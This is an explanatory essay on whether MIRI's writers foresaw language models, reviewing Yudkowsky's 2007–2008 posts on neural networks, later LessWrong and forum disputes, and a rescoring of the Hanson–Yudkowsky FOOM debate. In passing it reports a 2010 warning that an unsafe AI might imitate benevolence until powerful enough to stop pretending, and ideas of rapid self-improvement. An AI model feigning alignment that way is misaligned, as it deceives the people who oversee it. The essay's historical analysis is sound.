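# Did MIRI's thinkers foresee language models? The disputes since 2020

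## Who is being judged, and what would count as foreseeing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its writers have argued for more than two decades that machines smarter than people are coming, and that they will probably kill everyone unless somebody first works out how to give them the right goals. This problem is now called alignment. Most of the argument was made before any AI system could hold a conversation. The systems that eventually could were language models, which are neural networks (programs built from many simple adjustable units, loosely inspired by brain cells) that first learn to predict text. In 2020, a language model called GPT-3 turned out to have abilities that nobody had designed into it. Since then, MIRI's writers and their critics have disputed whether the old writings foresaw this, missed it, or are only compatible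 with it in hindsight.

### MIRI and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged about 20, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its aim was close to the opposite of its present one. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI", the older name for alignment. The turn was gradual, however. The institute's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly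 AI 1.0* (2001) had set out design features for a benevolent machine.

By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky spent much of 2006 to 2012 writing about reasoning, morality and AI, and those posts led to the community blog LessWrong. The institute took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on foundational mathematics. In 2017 its leaders saw the money and progress in AI, began to worry that dangerous systems might arrive fairly soon, and added a more engineering-heavy line of research. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". Since 2023 the institute has put most of its effort into persuading the public and governments to halt the race to smarter-than-human AI.

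Rob Bensinger, who long handled the institute's research communications, is the MIRI writer who appears most often in these disputes besides Yudkowsky and Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "The MIRI tradition" here means the arguments about advanced AI that these three and their colleagues produced under either of the institute's names.

Their confidence is unusual even among people who worry about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is broadly sympathetic to them, estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) that MIRI put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99 percent, and gave his own figure as under 25 percent. That confidence is a large part of why their old record matters. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, so people look at how the same writers did on questions that can now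 be checked.

The critics who recur are mostly people who know the tradition well:

- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 over how suddenly AI would overtake people, an exchange that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, shares much of the worry but expected progress to be smoother.
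- Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned Yudkowsky at length in a series of published dialogues.
- Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, has argued that language models undercut what MIRI used to say about human values.
- Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, both machine-learning researchers, reject MIRI's picture of how a trained network comes to have goals.

### What the tradition expected

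*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) is the fullest early statement of what a thinking machine would have to be. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", with many interdependent subsystems each doing a job within the whole. He divided the design into five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts, deliberation) and blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple process from which everything else would follow. He included neural networks among the tools that stand alone and get reused because they don't need such an elaborate structure around them. He thought they might help support the early stages of a real design, but not replace one.

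Yudkowsky called an AI built to improve itself a "seed AI". Programmers would assemble the first crude but complete mind by hand. At first it would improve only small parts of itself, against clear measures that the programmers supplied, and it would take on larger parts as it came to understand its own design better. By 2010 the institute was describing the later stages as potentially very fast. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that faster chips alone would not solve it. If the software came late, there might by then be a glut of hardware on which to run many fast copies of it, and the first AI able to do AI research might reach superintelligence before anybody could prepare. Yudkowsky calls such a rapid, local rise FOOM.

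On this picture, alignment had to be solved before the AI was built. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its own code, and its goals have to stay intact through all of them. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees might be possible here, because a computer chip runs code almost perfectly predictably. One cannot prove that a chess program will beat the world champion, but one can look inside and check that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to this order of work in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He wrote that solving Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody less careful would build it first. Yudkowsky answered that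 solving Friendliness and designing the AI were one problem: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

These texts contain passages that each side in the later disputes can quote. The 2010 paper also listed enormous datasets, and hardware that makes computationally demanding algorithms feasible, among the advantages that AI researchers had gained over their predecessors. It suggested that an AI might have to learn human values by observing people and asking them questions, and warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

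### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and small amounts to words like "a" or "located". In training, a program runs the model over text people have written and checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that the correct token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across a good part of the public internet. To produce text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and starts again from the longer text.

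The usual penalty for a model's guess is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the correct answer. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half, 3 for one eighth, and almost 0 for near-certainty. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen used this measure to describe what a model that predicts single characters learns as it trains, without anyone programming grammar into it. Blind guessing gives a penalty of 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space appears about every five characters, lowers it to about 5. Spelling and punctuation lower it to 3 or 4. Associations between words ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely) lower it below 3, and at about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are numerically tiny. A model that always follows "Janelle" with "she" beats one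 that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though readers would notice the difference. People doing the same task manage about 0.7 bits.

A model at this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. In an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten (2023), Alexander recalled that the raw GPT-3 responded badly to a direct order to write a poem about trees. He also retold the story of a user who asked the model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one, because the model was now completing a different document.

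Developers have since added two kinds of training. The first starts with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on examples of requests carried out well. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This first addition accounts for most of the difference between ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the models before it. The second, prominent since 2024, is reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics question or programming task, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever produced those. The solution need not appear in any human text. A system trained this way no longer only imitates what people have written, and arguments about "language models" often depend on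 whether the speaker means the raw predictor or the finished product.

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, surprised people with its fluency. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 117 times as many parameters and much the same design. It could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict the next token. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the standard example of scaling, which means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters while changing its design little. GPT-4 arrived in March 2023 and did well on professional exams. By late 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, which work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

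### Four claims that get run together

"Did they see it coming?" can mean any of the following.

1. Neural networks would work at all, as a route to powerful AI.
2. Scaling up text prediction would produce general ability.
3. It would happen at about the time it did.
4. Language models, having arrived, bear out (or undermine) what the tradition believed about alignment.

A person could believe in neural networks without believing in text prediction. DeepMind had built its champion Go player out of neural networks, but on Gwern's reading in 2020, its researchers expected general intelligence to need the right algorithms, which they would find one by one, with scale helping the search. OpenAI, by contrast, was betting that simple architectures and more computing would be enough. Gwern had been highly sceptical of such ideas in 2004, and wrote after GPT-3 that he had been wrong. So someone who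 spoke in favour of neural networks early on deserves credit on the first claim but possibly none on the second, and the same applies to blame for those who spoke against them.

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is also separate from predicting what it will be trained to do. The roboticist Hans Moravec used trends in computing power to predict, decades in advance, that the first AI systems approaching the human level would appear in the 2020s, and that calculation requires no opinion on how they will be trained. Gwern also asked whether anybody had predicted, quantitatively, that the abilities of GPT-3 would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to name a date for human-level AI, writing that they could not be confident it would come within a few decades and could not rule it out. Bourgon reports a later poll of most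 of MIRI's researchers, in the autumn of 2023, in which the median expectation was that general AI was 9 years away and one outlier said 52.

What language models imply for alignment is the hardest of these to settle, because people who agree on all the facts about GPT still draw different lessons. The early writers, as Scott Alexander describes them on Astral Codex Ten, had sorted future AIs into agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in September 2022 that a raw language model fit none of these categories because it was a simulator, able to play any character that a text called for. Alexander set out several possible responses. The argument may be irrelevant, since a superintelligence will be too different from GPT. The pure predictor may be safe, with the danger beginning when developers train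 it to play one helpful character, who may have bad goals of its own. Or the predictor may end up simulating dangerous agents even when nobody has asked for one. Alexander also expected pure text prediction to stay free of goals however good it got. He may be right, but that is little help with the agents of 2026, whose training went well beyond text prediction.

People in these disputes often answer one claim with a different one. For example, a critic points out that Yudkowsky had a low opinion of neural networks, and a defender replies that nobody knows how to give a network reliable goals. Both may be right, since the critic is talking about the route to powerful AI and the defender about its dangers.

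### Prediction, accommodation and the likelihood ratio

Predicting something means saying beforehand that it will happen, while accommodating it means showing afterwards that one's theory is compatible with it. Accommodation is easy, because a theory is compatible with everything it doesn't forbid. It still has some value, and the likelihood ratio gives some idea of how much. This ratio is the probability of an observation under one view, divided by its probability under a rival view.

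Take an invented case. In 2010 Ada holds that general AI will need a carefully designed architecture, and Ben holds that a simple network will do if it is large enough. Someone asks them both how likely it is that a text predictor will pass a bar exam by 2023. Ada says 2 percent and Ben says 20. Then one passes. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{Ben's view})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{Ada's view})}=\frac{0.20}{0.02}=10$$

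in Ben's favour. To use it, multiply it by the odds one started with. An onlooker who had thought Ada four times as likely as Ben to be right gave Ben odds of 1 to 4, and should now give 10 to 4, which moves Ben from 20 percent to about 71. Ben thought the event unlikely too, and he gains a great deal from it all the same.

Ada's view did not rule the result out, since she gave it 2 percent, but Ben gave it 10 times as much. A third forecaster, Cleo, found ten different outcomes equally plausible in 2010 and gave each of them 10 percent. She did better than Ada by a factor of 5 and worse than Ben by a factor of 2. How well a forecaster did therefore depends on the rival, and MIRI's writers can look quite different compared with the average AI researcher of 2010 than with the few people who were already betting on scale.

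Ada may also believe that a machine much smarter than people would be nearly impossible to control. If a text predictor was equally likely to pass the exam whether or not that is true, the ratio on this question is 1, and her belief about control should not change. "Our theory was about later systems" is a legitimate defence of this kind when it is true, but someone who uses it cannot also count the exam as a success for the theory.

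Hardly anyone involved in these disputes wrote down, in 2008 or 2010, a probability for anything resembling GPT-4. A scorer has to infer from old prose what its author would have said if asked. Because the scorer already knows what happened, it is easy to read foresight into a vague sentence or folly into a careless one. Dated passages specific enough that they could have turned out wrong deserve the most weight.

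## What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2007 and 2008

Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in these years appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Robin Hanson. Neural networks had produced few impressive results at the time. Gwern, who was already interested in them, recalled in 2023 that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher known for promoting his own laboratory's work, could boast of nothing better than winning a contest on simple handwritten digits. Critics now quote these posts as evidence that Yudkowsky dismissed the technology that later worked, and his defenders cite some of the same posts in reply.

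### The passages

*The "Outside the Box" Box*, from October 12, 2007, is about people who want to seem original, and Yudkowsky's first example is AI. He wrote that people outside the field all have the same idea for revolutionizing it: logical AI has failed for decades, so the answer must be neural networks, which work just like the human brain. He called this a cached thought, his term from the post *Cached Thoughts* for a ready-made answer retrieved from memory. He objected that the thought "has been around for three decades" and there was "still no general intelligence."

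He argued the point at more length in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky 2008). He saw no reason why a network of simple connected units should be intelligent just because it resembles a brain in one respect. He called the hope "science by voodoo doll" and compared it to building a computer shaped like a little person and waiting for it to walk. He made an exception for a network as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other. When commenters accused him of attacking a straw man, he named a project called Artificial Development, which had raised millions of dollars, and described its approach as "neurovoodoo". He said he had nothing but respect for researchers who understood that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters, suits some problems and not others.

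He went into the technical history in *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (November 17, 2008), "connectionist" being the older word for the neural-network approach. The story starts in 1957 with the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that a perceptron cannot learn "exclusive or", the rule that says yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and constant $b$, it would need

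$$b<0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. Since $b$ is negative, $w_1+w_2+b$ is larger still, so it cannot be below zero. Extra layers of units get round this if their outputs are not simply proportional to their inputs, but nobody knew how to train such a network. Backpropagation solved that problem. It works backwards from the error $E$ at the output, calculates how much each weight in each layer contributed to it, and moves every weight a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces it:

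$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}.$$

Developers still train language models this way. Yudkowsky thought the idea was so simple in retrospect that he would have guessed it took a couple of hours to find after the perceptron, but by his count it took seventeen years.

Yudkowsky understood the method and gave it some praise. He wrote that backpropagation worked well in practice on many problems and rested on deeper mathematics than logical AI did. He also called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, because more of the thinking happened on the chip, where he could look at it. His complaint was that enthusiasts marketed networks as a revolt against logic, as though the failure of one technique were evidence for its rival. He added that networks had also been "failing" for 30 years, though he did not think this alone justified any conclusion.

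He was much blunter about "good old-fashioned AI", meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit logical rules. He said these would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. Then, replying to a commenter who used the name Marvin Minsky, he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

The next day he published *Failure By Analogy* (Yudkowsky 2008), in which he asked why people compared their networks to a human's brain and not an earthworm's. He wrote that artificial networks shared only "the spiderwebby look" with biological ones. He suggested that brains might work well because evolution had spent so long selecting their design, and that neurons were just the poor building material it had to work with. He was fairly confident that the Wright brothers had calculated, without mentioning birds, that their plane would fly. He argued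 that someone building an AI should likewise be able to explain how it would become intelligent without pointing to a brain. He asked the same of people who expected large amounts of computing power to produce intelligence, an idea that was also a theme of his debate with Hanson.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades but were opaque. He wrote that a user had no idea how a network reached its decisions, and that the people who invented and refined the technique had not been thinking about long-term safety. He raised a similar worry about evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection. His "nightmare scenario" was being stuck with "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques which combine to yield non-Friendly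 AI", and having to redo three decades of work before anyone could build safe AI.

That paragraph looks accurate in 2026, when powerful networks are everywhere and researchers still struggle to explain how they reach their answers. But Yudkowsky did not say how likely the scenario was, or single out neural networks as the technique that would lead to it. A reader in 2008 would have learned from the paper that neural networks would be a bad basis for safe AI, but not that AI was likely to be built on them.

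### Turner's reading

Years later, LessWrong readers reopened the argument in the comments on the 2007 post. One wrote that its introduction had "aged very very poorly", and suspected that this way of thinking was why Yudkowsky had failed to foresee AlphaGo, the DeepMind neural-network Go player that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Alex Turner then collected the passages and asked readers how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write each one if he expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he did not. Turner did not think that someone who anticipated the modern revolution in neural networks could plausibly have written them.

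The LessWrong member arguing with him did not claim that Yudkowsky had anticipated it, only that the networks people were excited about in 2007 were not the ones that later succeeded. The member argued that nearly all the difficulty of making AlphaGo lay in choosing the right architecture and buying fast enough computers, and that enthusiasm for "neural networks" helped with neither. The member conceded that the received wisdom would have looked pretty good if it had been "we need faster computers". Another commenter replied that the brain analogy did contain that advice, because someone who thinks networks are like brains might expect them to show human-like abilities at human-like sizes. The commenter thought this view had been common and had aged well.

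Turner thought the point about 2007 networks was true but uninteresting, because nobody expected general AI from experiments that had already failed to produce it. To him, the important question was which line of research had a future. His opponent largely agreed, and accepted the passages as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment of which approaches would work, though not necessarily of which could be made safe.

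The reading that Yudkowsky was only mocking hype fits the voodoo-doll post, where he named his target when challenged. There is also evidence of how readers understood that post before neural networks became contentious. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* reposted it for discussion in June 2012, a few months before a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom. The attached summary, taken from the site's wiki, is entirely about the danger of reasoning from similarity and does not mention networks. The reading fits less well with "I'm no fan of neurons" and the suggestion that evolution used neurons because it had nothing better. Both remarks are about the technique, and Turner's two hypotheses do not predict them equally well.

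### Whether silence should count against a forecaster

Turner's opponent also suggested that even if Yudkowsky had known what modern networks could do, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing, because he would have worried about how to align them. If so, perhaps he should not be faulted for failing to publish such a forecast, though he can't get credit for one he kept secret.

Turner replied that there was a safe way to publish it. A forecaster can write down a prediction, run it through a hash function, and post the short string of characters that comes out. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, but once the forecaster reveals the text, anyone can run the same function and confirm that it is the original. Turner then appealed to conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability. Let $F$ mean that the forecaster foresaw the success of neural networks, and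 $H$ that he later reveals a correct hashed prediction. Then

$$P(F)=P(F\mid H)\,P(H)+P(F\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H).$$

The present estimate is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. So if seeing the hashed prediction would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower it.

The rule is correct, but it doesn't determine how far the estimate should fall. Suppose an onlooker gives a 20 percent chance that a forecaster foresaw the boom, and that someone who foresaw it would post a hash 10 percent of the time, while someone who didn't would end up with a correct one 0.1 percent of the time. If a correct hash appears, the estimate rises to about 96 percent. If none appears, it falls only to about 18 percent, because most people with foresight wouldn't have posted one either. If 80 percent of those with foresight would have posted one, its absence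 would lower the estimate to about 5 percent. The strength of Turner's argument therefore depends on how likely Yudkowsky would have been to hash his predictions. Doing so wasn't common practice in 2008, so the missing hash is weak evidence.

The other side accepted the rule for ideal reasoners but not for limited ones, who cannot hold an opinion on everything. They said that whether it applies depends on how predictions are scored. One system takes points from everyone who did not predict correctly and gives them to those who did. Another takes points only from people who predicted wrongly, so those who made no prediction lose nothing. They said the second system was closer to logical induction, a MIRI theory about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, and to infra-Bayesianism, a related theory for reasoners who cannot describe their whole environment.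 Turner liked the comparison and said he would think about it.

There is a case for not penalizing silence, since an economist shouldn't lose standing for failing to foresee an earthquake. But an AI theorist's silence about how AI will be built is more telling, and never penalizing silence favors people who speak only when they are sure. Even if silence carries no penalty, someone who said nothing about neural networks earns no credit, while people who correctly bet on them do.

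Yudkowsky wrote several posts that were cool or scornful about neural networks as a route to general AI. As Turner pointed out, someone with a dangerous secret could have left the subject alone, and pretending to expect little of networks would have been dishonest. It would also have been strange to guard the secret on a blog while publishing a paper the same year that gave neural networks as its first example of powerful but unsafe techniques. The public posts are much stronger evidence against foresight than the missing hash is.

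### Gwern's defence

In 2023 someone asked on LessWrong when, how and why Yudkowsky had changed his mind about neural networks. Gwern answered that Yudkowsky had never denied they could work. His main objection, Gwern said, was that they were black boxes, which would be far harder to make safe than systems designed from the start to be mathematically tractable. Gwern added that Yudkowsky had misjudged the timing, as had Gwern himself and nearly everyone else on the site who had looked at neural networks, because they had seemed extremely far off. Gwern had written much the same on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, as someone who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003.

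The literal claim holds for these texts. Yudkowsky explicitly ruled out good old-fashioned AI but never explicitly ruled out neural networks. In the November 2008 post he described a network that impressed him, which controlled a robot that learned to run in about a minute. But that network had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and he stressed that its builders knew how it worked. One critic on LessWrong therefore took the robot as an example of the carefully understood design Yudkowsky favoured, and as nearly the opposite of a modern language model.

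Gwern's account of the main objection fits the 2008 paper better than the blog posts. In the paper, Yudkowsky described neural networks as opaque and unsafe. On the blog, he asked why anyone expected them to be intelligent, and he called them more analysable than the alternative.

How much a mistake about timing should count against a forecaster depends on whom he is compared with, as it did with Ada and Ben. Gwern named only Shane Legg as having been right about the prospects and timing of deep learning, the modern use of networks with many layers. Even Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s partly for reasons that held up poorly. Half of his case was the growth of computing power, and the other half was excitement about discoveries in neuroscience, most of which, according to Gwern, DeepMind later forgot or abandoned in its designs. If almost everyone thought networks were decades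 away, Yudkowsky did no worse on that question than an ordinary researcher, but much worse than Legg.

Gwern wrote that he had been drawn to neural networks by the argument that humans are neural nets and so neural nets must work for general AI, which he called "so obviously correct". Yudkowsky had attacked a very similar argument in June and again in November 2008. He was right that it is not a proof, since two things can share a feature and differ in everything else, but it was a good guide to where to look. The brain showed that at least one large network could be intelligent, which left the question of how hard such a design would be to find. Yudkowsky gave that evidence very little weight, and someone who gave it more would have been better prepared for the later success of neural networks.

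### Whether one must understand intelligence to build it

In a long 2023 critique, Quintin Pope cited a 2008 post as Yudkowsky's explanation of why he didn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks. Pope immediately added that, more precisely, Yudkowsky was dismissing an argument based on their similarity to the brain. A commenter objected that this still misrepresented Yudkowsky, who had only said that sharing one feature with the brain would not give a design the brain's intelligence. The commenter said this claim had proved correct, because architecture matters and nobody would have reached general AI just by making a network wider. Pope answered that he found Turner's evidence of Yudkowsky's doubts convincing, and that the people who had based their optimism on the brain had been right to do so.

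A larger disagreement lay behind this one, over whether Yudkowsky believed that nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence. In another post from the period, he wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all one knows is that birds magically fly, and that the builder needs a concept of aerodynamic lift. He listed proposals for building AI, including running the most advanced neural-network algorithms on powerful computers, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet, and filling a machine with a huge quantity of knowledge. He thought they all let people believe they could build an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He granted that two other methods on the list would work, duplicating a human brain and evolving an AI by natural selection.

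One LessWrong commenter answered him with the example of the Montgolfier brothers, who made a working hot-air balloon while wrongly believing that smoke lifted it. They had seen fabric float over a fire, and they could build things and test them. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been "confidently wrong" about which routes would lead to intelligence, and considered that mistake forgivable in 2008, but not stretching the text to make him technically correct.

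Others tried to defend the claim. The researchers who build networks may understand intelligence better than they get credit for. Or perhaps people do not build these systems in the relevant sense. Gradient descent does most of the building, without understanding, and it needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, as one would expect if building without understanding is inefficient. The same commenter said Yudkowsky seemed to think that running a fixed algorithm on a bigger network would probably fail, and distinguished this from training a network until it learns new algorithms of its own.

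The point about gradient descent is a good one, and it also shows where Yudkowsky went wrong. By accepting evolution, he had already accepted that a process with no understanding could produce intelligence, given enough trials. Gradient descent is another such process, and it is vastly more efficient because it calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying changes at random. He had explained this advantage in the post about connectionism. But he doesn't seem to have considered it likely that gradient descent would be efficient enough to produce intelligence before people understood how intelligence works, if they ever did.

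He had earlier told a parable about people who want machines that do arithmetic but have no idea how arithmetic works. One of them proposes training neural networks, so that the machines will calculate without their creators ever knowing how. Yudkowsky meant this to sound foolish. A LessWrong reviewer later wrote that the parable "sort of anti-predicts the deep learning boom, but only sort of". In its favour, plain networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer had scaled badly, and researchers had needed better structures, such as convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. But researchers built the best systems for games and language by greatly enlarging one general architecture, without learning much about games or language. The reviewer faulted Yudkowsky somewhat for that, which seems fair.

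### The fundraiser thread

The dispute resumed at the end of 2025, when MIRI announced a $6 million fundraiser, its first in six years, on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter named Yarrow complained that MIRI had never explained why its case still held after the change from one kind of AI to another. Clara Collier had made the same complaint in her review of MIRI's new book. According to Yarrow, Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group in 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI.

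Another commenter said this looked "made up", at least the part about symbolic AI, and quoted the sentence about a computer the size of the moon. Yudkowsky had also criticized symbolic AI in his 2002 paper on the levels of intelligence. A third participant noted that there are many approaches besides deep learning and rules written in logic, including evolutionary methods and programs that reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky could therefore have doubted deep learning in 2016 without returning to the approach he had rejected in 2008. Somebody also asked Yarrow to find the original comment, and agreed that it would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster if it existed.

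Yarrow looked up the old exchanges and, on January 18, 2026, added a correction to the thread's comments. It said that they had misremembered important details of conversations with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018, and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable. Yarrow had also told the story in other threads, once dating it to about 2017, and corrected those too. The recollection is therefore not evidence either way. The other testimony about those years is hearsay. Thomas Kwa, answering the 2023 question on LessWrong, guessed that AlphaGo had changed Yudkowsky's mind, because Kwa had once heard someone who worked at MIRI say that the match surprised him. Yudkowsky's own admissions of error date from 2023.

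The fullest reply to Yarrow came from Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but said he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority. Symbolic AI versus deep learning, he wrote, "was never a crux", meaning that the conclusion had never depended on it. As Sabien understood him, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how general AI would be built, and offered his guesses tentatively. Sabien compared the situation to playing against Stockfish, a chess program so much stronger than any human that anyone can predict it will win without being able to predict its moves.

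Yudkowsky's posts from 2007 and 2008 show little indifference about which AI methods would work. He wrote that a whole family of methods would fail even on a computer the size of the moon. Still, MIRI's main argument for the danger of AI includes no claim about architecture, so someone who already accepts it need not give it up because neural networks succeeded first.

Yarrow replied that whether deep learning resembles human thinking, and whether the differences make it deadly, was "the whole ballgame". Sabien's own comment partly supports this. He allowed that the architecture might affect whether reliable alignment is possible at all, and he wrote that deep learning makes the problem worse because developers now grow their systems instead of crafting them from parts they understand. If that fact about the technology can raise the danger, other facts about it might lower it. Yarrow had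 quoted one possible example from Collier's review, that today's most capable systems learned from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. Sabien called that argument badly wrong and pointed to the online supplement to MIRI's book for the answer.

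## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, scored again after language models

Yudkowsky wrote his November 2008 posts about neural networks while arguing with Robin Hanson, on the same blog, over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They continued the argument in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm, and in writing until 2013, when MIRI collected the debate in a volume of about 700 pages. The volume is useful for judging Yudkowsky's foresight because Hanson expected the opposite on many points about how AI would develop, and readers can compare what each of them wrote at the time.

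### What they disagreed about

Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point show "a fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one system would pull far ahead of everything else. He wrote on page 236 of the debate volume that most critics doubted the speed, but Hanson doubted that the increase would be local.

His argument for speed was about feedback. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest gets a fixed amount $m$ each year, so the total received after $t$ years is $y=mt$. Someone who reinvests the interest earns more each year, in proportion to what has already built up:

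$$\frac{dy}{dt}=m\,y,\qquad y=e^{mt}.$$

People have used their brains to improve science and technology, but they have not yet used science to redesign their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking could use each improvement to make further ones. Although Yudkowsky did not believe that simple equations could describe such an AI, he thought its improvement would either run out quickly or explode, because steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

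Hanson answered with an example from the history of tools. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and it planned to use its tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never took over anything. Hanson argued, on page 10, that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, which he said work well because people have got many details right, so no brilliant theory would let one city suddenly beat all the others. He too expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast, but he thought the AIs, their owners and everyone around them would grow together.

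Neither man has won the main argument yet. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and their progress has neither stopped nor become explosive. But people still direct the research, so the loop Yudkowsky described, in which AI improves itself, is not yet complete.

### The scoring method

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, scores the smaller predictions that the two men made during their debate. 1a3orn took the predictions only from the debate volume, which made it harder to cherry-pick hits or misses. For each claim, 1a3orn asked which man's followers the next 15 years would have surprised more, which is an informal likelihood ratio. Hanson had explained on page 224 that a formal one would need a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. The volume has plenty of rival forecasts but very few probabilities.

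| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Pages in the volume | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, promising? | No | Yes | 226–228, 476, 497 | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a little | 26, 682 | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | 278–280, 339–340 | Hanson |
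| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | 663 | Hanson |
| What drives progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and accumulated content | 257, 497, 601, 613, 627–628 | Hanson |
| How much does human knowledge matter? | Little, given the right architecture | A great deal | 448–449 | Unclear |
| Does AI need few insights or many? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Many small ones | 10, 144, 351, 445, 450, 496 | Unclear |

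### Cyc and brain emulation

Cyc is Douglas Lenat's project to write down common knowledge by hand as logical statements. "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link between an entry for Bob and an entry for engineers, and a program draws conclusions from millions of such links. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that modified some of its own rules, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other collection was nearly as large.

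Yudkowsky called almost all of the content in Lenat's database, Cyc, "fake knowledge". He proposed testing this by replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do (p. 228). The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before, while Cyc would be left with some counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. That is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc's approach was right. Language models later acquired a great deal of knowledge by being trained on English sentences, without needing Lenat's database. By 2011, Hanson had already acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

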